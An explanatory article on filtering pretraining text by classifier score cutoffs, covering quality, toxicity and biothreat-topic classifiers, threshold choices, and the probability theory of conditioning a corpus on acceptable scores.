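# Filtering Training Text by a Score Cutoff: Conditioning a Corpus on Acceptable Scores

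## What it means to filter training text by a score

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a large language model, a developer feeds the model a very large collection of documents, called a corpus, and adjusts the model until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Most of the text comes from the public web. Before training starts, developers usually run software that gives each document a numerical score, and they discard documents whose scores fall on the wrong side of a cutoff. The score can represent the quality of the writing, its toxicity, or how closely it touches a dangerous subject such as biological weapons.

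Pretraining uses maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method that looks for the model settings under which the observed data would have been most probable. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) accordingly describes language models as estimates of a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Suppose the words "the train was" occur a thousand times in a corpus and "late" follows in 300 of those places. Training pulls the model towards a probability of 30% for "late", whether or not the writers were telling the truth, because any other figure would make the thousand passages, taken together, less probable. Likewise, a perfectly trained model with unlimited capacity would produce recipes, insults and lecture notes exactly as often as the corpus contains them. Real models only approximate this corpus distribution, which gives the probability of drawing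 each document at random from the unfiltered collection.

Raw web text is a poor thing for a model to approximate. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that began in 2007 and now holds petabytes of data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that such text contains a lot of boilerplate and gibberish, and that training on it can make a model worse, possibly because hardly anyone wants a model to produce such text. Korbak lists other things people write that a developer would rather not reproduce: threats, profanity, private details about living people, false claims, and viewpoints that are more prominent online than in the population.

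### One page on its way through a pipeline

Suppose a web page on which a retired sailor explains the tides goes through the process that Penedo and colleagues used to build FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of educational web text. The page arrives as HTML, and an extraction program strips away the menu, cookie notice and advertising around the sailor's paragraphs. Common Crawl also supplies plain-text versions of its pages, but these kept so much menu text that models trained on them did clearly worse than models trained on text extracted from the HTML.

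The next steps apply simple rules. They remove a page if its address is on a blocklist of adult sites, if a language classifier gives English a score below 0.65, or if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Another step compares pages with one another and deletes near copies. Most of these rules are already crude scores with cutoffs.

Then a small model estimates the text's educational value, and the pipeline rounds the estimate to a whole number from 0 to 5. The pipeline keeps the page if this score is at least the threshold t, which here is 3. If the raw estimate for the tides page is 2.6, it rounds to 3 and the page is kept. If the estimate is 2.4, it rounds to 2 and the page is left out of the training data. A page that scores 3 counts for as much in training as one that scores 5. No step in this process checks whether the sailor is right about the tides.

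### Three kinds of score

A quality classifier scores documents by how closely they resemble text that someone has chosen as good. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trained one on about 400,000 documents. Half were ordinary web pages. The other half, the reference set, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The classifier learns to tell the two halves apart, and the probability it assigns to a new document belonging with the reference set is that document's score. A simple explanation of why the sky is blue should score higher than a list of spare-part numbers.

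*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal classifier of this type ranks documents by how much more likely they are in the reference set than on the ordinary web. A kind of page that is common in both gets a middling score, even if it is very typical of the reference set. The choice of reference set also has large effects. When Li and colleagues replaced theirs with Wikipedia and changed nothing else, the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on a core set of 22 tasks fell from 41.0 to 35.7.

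FineWeb-Edu's classifier is of the same kind but learned from labels. Penedo and colleagues had a large language model, Llama 3, rate 460,000 web pages for educational value, then trained a model that needs much less compute to reproduce the ratings. Their prompt told Llama 3 to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages. So "quality" here means whatever the prompt asked for. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses the word only for a document's usefulness in pretraining as predicted by a classifier, and treats that prediction as a stand-in for benchmark results, not as a property of the document.

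A toxicity classifier scores text for abuse. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual open model, describes separate classifiers for each language, trained mainly on examples labeled for racial, sexual and religious bias, bias about ability, and violence. A forum post that insults a religious group should get a high score and a thread about tomatoes a low one. Since high is bad here, flipping the sign lets the rule "keep if the score is at least t" cover this case as well. For years researchers mostly sent text to Perspective API instead of using their own classifiers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls this scoring service the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active only until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the scorer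 used in much of the older work.

The third kind of score concerns what a document is about. A well-written, polite virology paper passes a quality filter and a toxicity filter, but may still be the document a developer most wants to leave out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step filter for knowledge related to biological threats. The first step keeps any document with fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which accounts for more than nine in ten documents. The rest go to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which estimates the probability that the text contains the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes documents that score above a threshold. The keyword step takes little compute, and the classifier is meant to keep harmless biology documents that the keyword step flags. In the main pretraining phase, O'Brien and colleagues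 used only the keyword list, accepting that it would remove too much.

Developers can also filter by several scores at once. *CuraWeb* (2026) keeps a document only if its scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety are all acceptable.

### Absolute and percentile cutoffs

FineWeb-Edu's "at least 3 out of 5" is an absolute cutoff. The minimum score is fixed, so a better crawl yields more text. Li and colleagues instead used a percentile cutoff and kept the top 10% of documents. With this kind of cutoff, the minimum score depends on the pool, and the same share of documents is kept however good or bad the pool is. To set it, a developer scores a sample of the corpus and finds the score that the desired share of documents exceeds. It matters whether that share is measured in documents or tokens, because documents differ in length and a tenth of them may not hold a tenth of the tokens.

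In practice the two differ less than this suggests. Penedo and colleagues chose the cutoff of 3 by trying several thresholds and keeping the one that gave the best balance between knowledge tests and other benchmarks, rather than by deriving it from a theory of education.

A percentile cutoff also depends on which documents are ranked together. *Apertus* describes removing the most toxic 5% of documents within each language. This keeps a language from losing more documents just because its classifier gives higher scores, but it also removes the same share from every language, whether or not they are equally toxic. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, rank web pages for quality within each of 24 topics, so a page about sport is compared only with other pages about sport.

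The cutoff also determines which mistakes a filter makes. *DETER* (2026) includes a filter for medical text that removes the highest-scoring documents until it has removed a fifth of the corpus's tokens. On test documents, this caught 99% of the medical ones, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. With the same classifier, the threshold with the best F1 score, a common measure that balances missed documents against false alarms, would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. Which threshold is better depends on whether the developer is more concerned about leaving medical documents in or losing a lot of harmless text.

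### Choosing a threshold is choosing a target

Pretraining fits a model to the frequencies in its corpus, so filtering the corpus changes the distribution the model learns. Rejected documents get probability zero, and the probabilities of the remaining documents all rise by the same factor so that they sum to one. The filter therefore conditions the corpus distribution on a document having an acceptable score.

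A quality cutoff can greatly change the mix of documents in a corpus. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents: 50 shop pages, 30 forum posts and 20 encyclopedia-style articles. If the cutoff passes 10% of the shop pages, 20% of the forum posts and 70% of the articles, the filtered corpus has 5 shop pages, 6 forum posts and 14 articles. Articles rise from 20% of the corpus to 56%, so a model trained on it will learn to write like an encyclopedia more often than not. The choice of threshold produced this mix without anyone setting it directly.

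Filtering also doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of text a model trains on. Penedo and colleagues trained every model in a comparison on the same number of tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the data to match the unfiltered model. When the number of training tokens is fixed, other text replaces whatever the filter removes, so an experiment on filtering measures the combined effect of the removal and the replacement.

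Filtering can also shape a model's character. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) mentions proposals to reduce the number of stories about misbehaving AI, on the theory that a model may learn to imitate what it reads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, finds filtering more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. It also notes that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, which a score for a single document captures badly.

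### What the evidence has to settle

The most immediate worry is that a strict filter can leave too little text to train on. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates each candidate rule by how much it raises the average judged quality of the remaining text per share of tokens removed, so random deletion would rate zero. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) questions whether so much text needs to be removed. It compares standard filters with the unfiltered pool and concludes that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to poor text. Filtering can also change the mix of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than its parent corpus, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

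A strict cutoff also relies on the score among the few highest-scoring documents, where it is hardest to check. Reflection AI tested the public classifiers from DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu on a small set of pages, hand-picked to be tricky, and measured how often each ranked a good page above a bad one. The DataComp-LM classifier did so 65% of the time and the FineWeb-Edu classifier 52%, where guessing gives 50%. But a score that disagrees with people can still select helpful text, because Li and colleagues found human judgments of quality to be of limited use in picking training data.

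What a model still understands after filtering is harder to predict from the corpus alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but could use it when given the relevant text. A hard cutoff may also be the wrong way to select documents. Ettinger and colleagues compare it to a step, which includes no copies of documents below the line and treats all documents above it equally. They report better results from a rising curve that repeats the best documents several times when data is scarce.

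A mathematical derivation can show that an effect follows from certain assumptions, but it usually cannot show that the effect is large. For instance, the ranking result of Nait Saada and colleagues assumes an ideal classifier, while developers use small, fast ones because they have billions of pages to score.

An audit compares a corpus before and after filtering, without training a model. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports on a quality filter that kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that other filters had marked as harmful. This is strong evidence against trusting a quality filter to remove abuse, though it depends on the other filters being right about what is harmful. The audit also doesn't show how a model trained on the filtered corpus would behave.

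That requires controlled training runs, in which models share an architecture, a training recipe and a token budget and differ only in their data. The weakness of such runs is that they are small. Penedo and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1.7 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues ran their benchmark at up to 6.9 billion. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of ten curation methods at smaller sizes agreed well with the ranking at the largest (correlations from 0.84 to 0.98). The best threshold may carry over to larger models less reliably than the best method. When Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty quality tiers, the smallest models did best on the top three tiers and the largest ones tested did best on the top six. Small runs can also make a strict filter look better than it would at full size, because they never exhaust the good text that a full-sized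 run would have to repeat. Reflection AI therefore shrinks the data pool along with the model.

Finally, published recipes record what developers did in full training runs. They are the only evidence at full scale, but they reflect developers' judgment as well as experimental results. Reflection AI kept the top nine tiers for its final model, more than any of its experiments had favoured, because the final run was much longer than the tests and the company preferred to err on the side of breadth. That may well have been right, but the report includes no full-scale run with six tiers for comparison. Many developers publish far less, and Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets.

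## The mathematics of conditioning a corpus on an acceptable score

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 different documents: 300 about science, 500 about sport and 200 works of fan fiction. A filter scores them all and keeps 410: 240 about science, 150 about sport and 20 works of fan fiction. This example is enough to work out most of what probability theory implies about score cutoffs.

### The filtered distribution

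Let p be the corpus distribution, so that p(x) here is 1/1,000 for every document. The score is s(x), the threshold is t, and the acceptable-score event A occurs when a document drawn from p has a score of at least t. The kept fraction Z is the probability of A:

Z = Σ p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ t]

The sum runs over all documents, and the indicator 1[s(x) ≥ t] equals 1 if a document reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. In the example, Z is 0.41, so 41% of documents pass the filter. If p instead draws each document with probability proportional to its length in tokens, Z is the share of tokens that pass. The formulas below hold in both cases.

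Conditioning on A means dividing the probability of "x, and x is acceptable" by the probability of A. This gives the filtered distribution, f for short:

f(x) = p(x | A) = p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ t] / Z

Each kept document rises from 1/1,000 to 1/410.

Z is also the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, which draws documents from p one at a time and stops at the first that passes. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that this procedure produces exactly the filtered distribution. It takes 1/Z draws on average. In one of the paper's experiments, a small Google model, Gemma-2B, wrote texts of 30 tokens, and the filter accepted those containing the word "amazing". The acceptance rate was 0.0023, so each accepted text took about 435 attempts on average. Most work on this mathematics concerns filters on a model's outputs rather than on a corpus,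 but the basic identities apply to both because they need only a probability distribution and a yes-or-no test.

Filtering divides the probability of every kept document by the same Z, so the ratio between any two of them does not change. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences pass the filter, the first is still exactly 100 times more likely afterwards. They consider this a virtue because the filter preserves the model's knowledge. The filter also preserves errors, so if a misconception is three times as common as its correction among the documents that pass, it stays three times as common.

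The formula connects to training through the objective in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). There a document contributes its log-likelihood if its score exceeds t and contributes nothing otherwise. If m(x) is the probability that the model assigns to document x, the average contribution is

Σ p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ t] · ln m(x) = Z · Σ f(x) · ln m(x)

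Z only rescales the total, so the same model maximises both sides, and the best possible model is f itself. Korbak and colleagues score a document by averaging the scores of its sentences, so a long page with one insult can pass. Because A is an event about whole documents, a model that matched f perfectly would still occasionally produce that insult.

### The smallest change that satisfies the cutoff

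Plenty of other distributions contain only acceptable documents. A developer could print one excellent article 410 times. What sets f apart is that it changes the corpus distribution least, if "least" refers to KL divergence. For two distributions r and p,

KL(r ‖ p) = Σ r(x) · ln( r(x) / p(x) )

This is the log of the ratio of a document's probability under r to its probability under p, averaged over documents drawn from r. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

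Let r be any distribution that gives probability only to acceptable documents. On those documents p(x) equals Z · f(x), so ln(r(x)/p(x)) equals ln(r(x)/f(x)) − ln Z. Averaging over r gives

KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ f) − ln Z

The last term is the same for every r, and KL(r ‖ f) is never negative and is zero only when r = f. So f is the unique closest distribution, and its KL divergence from p is −ln Z. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof for what it calls the "filtered model" and identifies that model as the I-projection of the original distribution, a concept it credits to Csiszár (1975).

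In the example, −ln 0.41 is about 0.89 nats. The corpus that repeats a single article is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, from p. The cutoff makes 0.89 of that unavoidable, and the other 6.02 (ln 410) comes from discarding 409 acceptable documents, which the cutoff did not require. A filter that keeps 95% of documents moves the corpus 0.05 nats from p, and one that keeps 10% moves it 2.30. Each halving of the kept fraction adds 0.69.

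None of these figures depends on which documents the filter rejects. Deleting the best 590 documents gives the same KL divergence as deleting the worst 590 or a random 590, even though random deletion would hardly affect a trained model except by reducing the supply of text. KL divergence therefore measures the amount of selection but not its quality.

A second measure of the change is the total variation distance between the original and filtered distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *THINKSAFE* that this distance equals 1 − Z, so the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 − Z. If a toxicity filter keeps 95% of documents, the share with any given property, such as being in French or giving the correct date for the Battle of Hastings, changes by at most five percentage points. For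 a quality filter that keeps 10%, the limit is 90 points, which rules out almost nothing.

### A cutoff as the limit of exponential weights

Reinforcement learning can also reach the same distribution. Suppose each acceptable document has a reward R(x) of 1 and every other document has a reward of 0. Maximising the average reward doesn't single out f, because a corpus that repeats one acceptable article also has an average reward of 1. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty equal to the KL divergence from p multiplied by a temperature β, which sets the penalty's weight. The best distribution is then a tilt of p, meaning p multiplied by a non-negative function of the reward, here exp(R(x)/β), and renormalised. Korbak interprets this as Bayesian inference, with p as the prior and the exponential factor as evidence about what people want.

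With rewards of 1 and 0, every acceptable document gets a weight of exp(1/β) and every unacceptable one a weight of 1. The unacceptable documents together therefore keep the following share of the probability:

(1 − Z) / (1 − Z + Z · exp(1/β))

| β | Unacceptable share left when Z = 0.41 | Unacceptable share left when Z = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6% | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 16.3% | 54.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.96% | 5.7% |
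| 0.1 | 0.0065% | 0.041% |

The share falls quickly but is never zero at a positive β. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that the tilted distribution converges to the filtered one as β goes to 0. So conditioning is the limiting case of this exponential tilt. A cutoff gets there directly with an indicator tilt, which multiplies by 1 or 0. One can also think of it as a reward of minus infinity for rejected documents, which gives them a weight of zero at any temperature. (Putting the graded score s(x) in the exponent is a different operation, because it also favours some acceptable documents over others.)

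The table's two columns differ a lot, which Dymetman considers a practical problem. To get 90% acceptable output, β has to be about 0.23 if 10% of the original output was acceptable, and 0.45 if half of it was. Because β alone is a poor guide to how clean the result will be, he suggests choosing the desired share of acceptable output and calculating β from it.

He also shows that the convergence is one-sided. KL(f ‖ tilted) shrinks to zero with β, while KL(tilted ‖ f) is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted distribution gives some probability to documents that f rules out. Standard reinforcement learning minimises KL(m ‖ target), where m is the model, so it can't use f as its target, because the divergence is infinite for any model that gives rejected text any probability. Pretraining on a filtered corpus minimises KL(f ‖ m), which is normally finite. As Kruszewski and colleagues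 explain, this direction penalises a model heavily for missing any kind of text that the target contains, and only lightly for putting some probability on text outside it. A model trained on a filtered corpus should therefore tend to cover everything that passed the filter, while giving some probability to text that didn't.

### Why the mix of topics shifts

When topics pass a cutoff at different rates, Bayes' rule gives their new shares:

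new share = old share × pass rate / Z

A topic's pass rate is the fraction of its documents that reach the threshold. Z is the average pass rate, weighted by each topic's share of the corpus before filtering. In the example, Z = 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.41.

| Topic | Old share | Pass rate | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 30% | 80% | 58.5% |
| Sport | 50% | 30% | 36.6% |
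| Fan fiction | 20% | 10% | 4.9% |

A topic's share of the corpus grows if its pass rate is above 41% and shrinks if it is below. Filtering multiplies the ratio between two topics by the ratio of their pass rates. There were 1.5 science documents for each story before the filter, and science passes eight times as often, so afterwards there are 12. Because no pass rate can exceed 100%, a topic's share can rise at most by a factor of 1/Z, which is 2.4 here and 10 for a filter that keeps a tenth of the corpus. A topic disappears entirely if none of its documents pass. The formula also applies to genres, dialects or websites. It takes the pass rates as given, and they can only be found by auditing a real filter.

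The KL divergence of 0.89 nats splits into a change between topics and a change within them. The between-topic part compares the two columns of shares:

0.585 · ln(0.585/0.30) + 0.366 · ln(0.366/0.50) + 0.049 · ln(0.049/0.20) ≈ 0.21

Within a topic, the filter is again conditioning on A, so the divergence is minus the logarithm of that topic's pass rate. Weighted by the new shares, this comes to

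0.585 · (−ln 0.80) + 0.366 · (−ln 0.30) + 0.049 · (−ln 0.10) ≈ 0.68

The two parts add up to 0.89 nats, and less than a quarter of the change is visible in the topic shares. Sport alone accounts for 0.44 of the remaining 0.68 nats, the within part, because it is still a large topic and the filter rejected 70% of it. Neither that total nor the topic shares show whether the filter kept only polished match reports and removed the fan chatter, or thinned out the sports pages more or less at random. Sorting the documents more finely, say by topic and style together, would move some of the divergence from the within part to the between part, but no classification can bring the between part above −ln Z.

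This decomposition shows what a developer gains by setting a separate cutoff for each group, as Apertus's developers did for languages. If all groups have the same pass rate, the between-group part is zero. The total is still −ln Z, so all of the change happens within the groups.

### What happens to the next word

A language model produces one token at a time, so we need to express the filtered distribution as next-token probabilities. Let u be a prefix, meaning the beginning of a document. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) defines the probability of a prefix as the total probability of all strings that begin with it. The probability of a token v after u is then the probability of the prefix uv divided by the probability of u.

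Let h(u) be the chance that a document from the unfiltered corpus passes the filter, given that it begins with u. The documents that begin with u and pass have a total probability of p(u) · h(u). Those that begin with uv and pass have p(u) · p(v | u) · h(uv). Dividing the second by the first gives the filtered next-token probability:

f(v | u) = p(v | u) · h(uv) / h(u)

Each continuation is reweighted by the chance that the finished document will pass. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on making models obey a formal grammar, calls h the survival probability and identifies the formula as a version of Doob's h-transform, a standard tool for conditioning a random process on how it ends. Multiplying the formula over all the tokens of a document gives f(x) again, which confirms the formula. Each h in a numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving p(x) times the final h, which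 is 1 or 0, divided by the first h, which is Z.

Suppose we filter a corpus for toxicity, and in that corpus "The referee was" is followed by "late" 60% of the time and "an" 40% of the time. Documents that continue with "late" pass the filter 90% of the time. Those that continue with "an" pass only 30% of the time, because many of them go on to "an idiot" or worse. Then h(u) is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and after filtering the probabilities are about 82% for "late" and 18% for "an". The probability of "an" falls by more than half, even though the word itself is harmless, because the filter removes more of the documents that continue with it.

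Blocking words at generation time doesn't have this effect. Kim and colleagues consider a filter that rejects any text containing "malaria". Filtering makes a prefix like "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely, whereas a model that merely can't output "malaria" produces that prefix as often as before and then has to finish the sentence another way. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that blocking impossible tokens at a given step matches true conditioning only if all the permitted tokens have the same survival probability.

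A sampler can satisfy the rule every time and still be far from the filtered distribution. In the "amazing" experiment, Kim and colleagues let Gemma-2B write freely and, if "amazing" hadn't appeared in the first 29 tokens, forced it in as the thirtieth. Every text then satisfied the rule, but the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the sampler was 6.06 nats, compared with −ln 0.0023, or about 6.07, for the unmodified model. By this measure, forcing the word in brought the model almost no closer to the target. Their own method, which trains the model towards the filtered distribution and then rejects any texts that lack the word, reduced the divergence to 0.63 nats.

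Using this kind of foresight at generation time requires estimating h at each step, as *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) does with an approximation. Computing h exactly is intractable in general. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that computing the necessary probabilities is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, even if the only condition is that the text ends at a given length. The proof uses a model that writes a random string of bits, then stops if the string solves the formula and writes one more bit if it doesn't. One can then calculate the number of solutions from the probability of the shorter length. A developer who filters a corpus doesn't need to compute these probabilities, because the documents are already finished. The documents that pass the filter contain each continuation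 in roughly the right proportion, so the model can learn the reweighted frequencies by ordinary counting and fitting.

### The ideal target and the trained network

The filtered distribution f is an ideal target, and a trained network differs from it in ways that more careful filtering can't fix.

The most basic difference is that a network gives every token some probability, because its last step, the softmax function, turns internal numbers into probabilities that are always above zero. Kim and colleagues imagine deleting every text that contains the token "bad" and fine-tuning a model on the rest. The model would use the token less often, but could still produce it. They add that the fine-tuning would probably need a huge dataset, since the model never sees an explicit example of what to avoid. Softmax has the same effect in pretraining from scratch, but the need for a huge dataset is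 less of a concern there because the model hasn't already learned to use the token.

A network may also be unable to represent what the filter selects for. Dymetman gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. The "documents" are all 27 sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the filter accepts the nine in which the first and last tokens match. The original model produces an acceptable sequence about 35% of the time. He then finds the bigram model that best fits the filtered distribution. A bigram model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the last. The best one produces acceptable sequences only about 39% of the time, even though every sequence in the filtered distribution is acceptable. Modern networks can use thousands of earlier tokens and could easily represent this filter, but the example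 shows that a clean corpus doesn't guarantee clean output.

Kim and colleagues prove that the problem has no general solution. For example, suppose each document consists of a logic puzzle followed by a proposed answer, and a filter keeps the documents whose answers are correct, which is quick to check. The filtered distribution gives a positive probability to the beginning of a document only if the puzzle has a solution, so a model that matched it exactly could distinguish solvable puzzles from unsolvable ones. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no model that computes its next-token probabilities in a reasonable (polynomial) time can do that for all puzzles. This is a worst case, and little web text resembles it. But a milder form of the difficulty arises when a filter judges a document by its ending, because the model must then predict from the opening lines how the document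 will turn out.

### Prefixes that no accepted document contains

The next-token formula divides by h(u). If no document beginning with u passes the filter, h(u) is zero, the formula gives 0/0, and the filtered distribution has no next-token probabilities after u. For example, if a toxicity filter rejects every document that opens with a certain slur, the filtered corpus doesn't determine how the model should respond when a user types that slur. The model will still respond, because a network assigns probabilities after any input.

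*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) argues that low test loss can't explain how language models behave, and that training can't determine their behavior either. KL(f ‖ m) is an average over text that f can produce, so it doesn't depend on what m does after a prefix that has probability zero under f. Two models can fit the data perfectly and still respond to such a prefix in completely different ways.

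They demonstrated this with a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, trained on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then prompted the model with strings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in training, and checked whether its completions still obeyed the first. On average over 20 training runs, 43.7% did, compared with none for an untrained network. Two further models received extra training signals, one designed to encourage the matching rule on such prompts and the other to undermine it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they kept the matching rule. The ordinary model's 43.7% therefore came from the inductive biases of the network and its training, meaning the built-in tendency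 to generalise in some ways rather than others. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, extended the test to recurrent networks and other architectures to find out how much the network's design matters.

Probabilities of exactly zero occur in practice. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (2024) gives an example unrelated to filtering. If a tokenizer always merges a certain sequence of letters into one token, that sequence never appears as separate tokens in the training documents, and the next-token probability after those separate tokens is undefined. For filtered topics and insults, a very small probability is probably more common than zero. The slur may survive in a court report or a novel that passed the filter. The target is then defined and matches how those documents continue, for example with the next line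 of testimony instead of a second insult.

Training enforces that only weakly. If a prefix has a probability of one in a billion under f, predictions after it that are off by 10 nats add only a hundred-millionth of a nat to the model's average loss, which no developer would notice. Reizinger and colleagues make the same point about learning from examples in the prompt by constructing pairs of distributions that are almost indistinguishable by KL divergence, even though only one in each pair has this ability.

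The prompt can supply some of the information missing from the training data. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, study instructions that never occurred with the intended task in pretraining, such as a company's private label for a familiar operation. They prove that if the model knows the task and the prompt includes worked examples, the error due to the instruction shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The proof assumes a particular way of extending the model's probabilities beyond its training data, and Tong and colleagues stress that the data alone don't determine that extension. A real network may extend them differently, so its behaviour on rejected text should be measured in experiments.

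## Hard cutoffs and exponential weights compared in theory

With a graded score, a developer can cut the corpus at a threshold, or keep every document and use the score as the reward in an exponential tilt. The tilt maximizes the mean score subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the corpus, while the cutoff maximizes it subject to a limit on how much any single document's share may grow.

Suppose a corpus has four documents with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, each making up a quarter of it. A cutoff at 2 keeps two documents, each now half the corpus. The mean score is then 2.5, and the KL divergence from the original corpus is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. An exponential tilt with the same KL divergence gives the four documents 1%, 4%, 18% and 77%. Its mean score is higher, at 2.70, but it triples the top document's share, while the cutoff doubles it.

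### The highest mean score for a given KL divergence

Let e be the tilted distribution, so that e(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/β) / N, where the constant N makes the probabilities sum to one. For any distribution r over the same documents, putting this formula into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(r ‖ e) = KL(r ‖ p) − (mean score under r)/β + ln N

Rearranged, this says

mean score under r = β · [ KL(r ‖ p) + ln N − KL(r ‖ e) ]

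The last term is zero when r = e and reduces the mean for every other r. So any other r that is no further from the corpus than e is has a lower mean score. Dymetman uses the same identity to prove that a tilt is the unique optimum under the KL penalty described earlier.

Finance has an equivalent result, with losses in place of scores. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) describes the entropic value-at-risk, the highest average loss under any distribution within a given KL divergence of the expected one. Exponentially tilting the expected distribution produces the distribution with this highest average loss.

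The exponential shape depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, penalise KL(p ‖ r) instead of KL(r ‖ p) and find that the best rule multiplies each probability by β/(c − s(x)), where c is a constant above the highest score. In this direction, the divergence from the corpus to a hard cutoff is infinite, as is the divergence from a tilt to a hard cutoff.

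For gentle reweighting, the choice of divergence hardly matters. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) derives the best weights for a family of smooth divergences when the permitted change is small, and finds that they are approximately linear in the score. With KL divergence, these weights raise the mean score by about √(2 · KL) standard deviations.

### The highest mean score without repeating text

Now suppose a developer has a pool of 10 trillion tokens and will train on 1 trillion, without using any document twice. Using a document once makes its share of the training text ten times its share of the pool, which is the maximum. In general, if the training text is a fraction Z of the pool, the restriction is r(x) ≤ p(x)/Z.

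A cutoff that keeps exactly the fraction Z gives the highest mean score under this restriction. To prove it, let f be the filtered distribution and r any other distribution that obeys the limit. Both sum to one, so subtracting the threshold t from every score doesn't change the difference between their means:

mean under f − mean under r = Σ [f(x) − r(x)] · [s(x) − t]

On documents that pass, f(x) is already at the limit, so both brackets are zero or positive. On rejected documents, f(x) is zero and the score is below t, so the first bracket is zero or negative and the second is negative. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or positive, so r can't have a higher mean score than f.

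If no threshold keeps exactly the right amount, the document at the boundary gets part of the weight, as *Worst-case sensitivity* shows. In finance, this maximum is called the conditional value-at-risk. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the same limit to train models on the examples they handle worst, with a model's error on an example in place of the score.

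The proof also covers limited repetition. If the developer allows each document to be used up to four times, the limit rises to 40 times the original share, and the best choice is a stricter hard cutoff that keeps only the top 2.5%, with every document used four times. The proof assumes that a fourth reading of a document is worth as much as the first, which is doubtful.

### Effective sample size

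Unequal weights have a cost that the mean score doesn't show. If one document has 77% of the weight, a corpus of four documents is worth much less than four. The effective sample size measures this. For documents with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, it is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

When k documents have equal weight and the rest have none, the formula gives k. The cutoff in the four-document example therefore has an effective size of 2, while the tilt has an effective size of 1.6. The formula comes from the statistics of averages, where it gives the number of measurements whose plain average would be as noisy as the weighted average, assuming all measurements are independent and equally noisy.

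The effective share is the effective size divided by the number of documents in the corpus. For a cutoff, this share is Z. Levy and colleagues use a related quantity, the χ² divergence D, which is half the average of (w − 1)², where w is the factor by which a document's probability changes. The effective share equals 1/(1 + 2D), so setting an upper limit on D is the same as setting a minimum effective size.

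The effective share is at most exp(−KL). The reciprocal of the effective share is the average of w over the reweighted corpus, KL is the average of ln w over the same corpus, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The effective share equals exp(−KL) only if all the remaining documents have the same w, as they do after a cutoff. So for a given KL divergence, a cutoff gives the largest possible effective size, and an exponential tilt gives the largest possible mean score.

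### An example with normally distributed scores

Suppose the scores in a very large corpus follow a standard normal distribution. Keeping the top 10% requires a threshold of 1.28. The remaining documents have a mean score of 1.755. The KL divergence is −ln 0.10 = 2.303 nats, and the effective size is 10% of the corpus.

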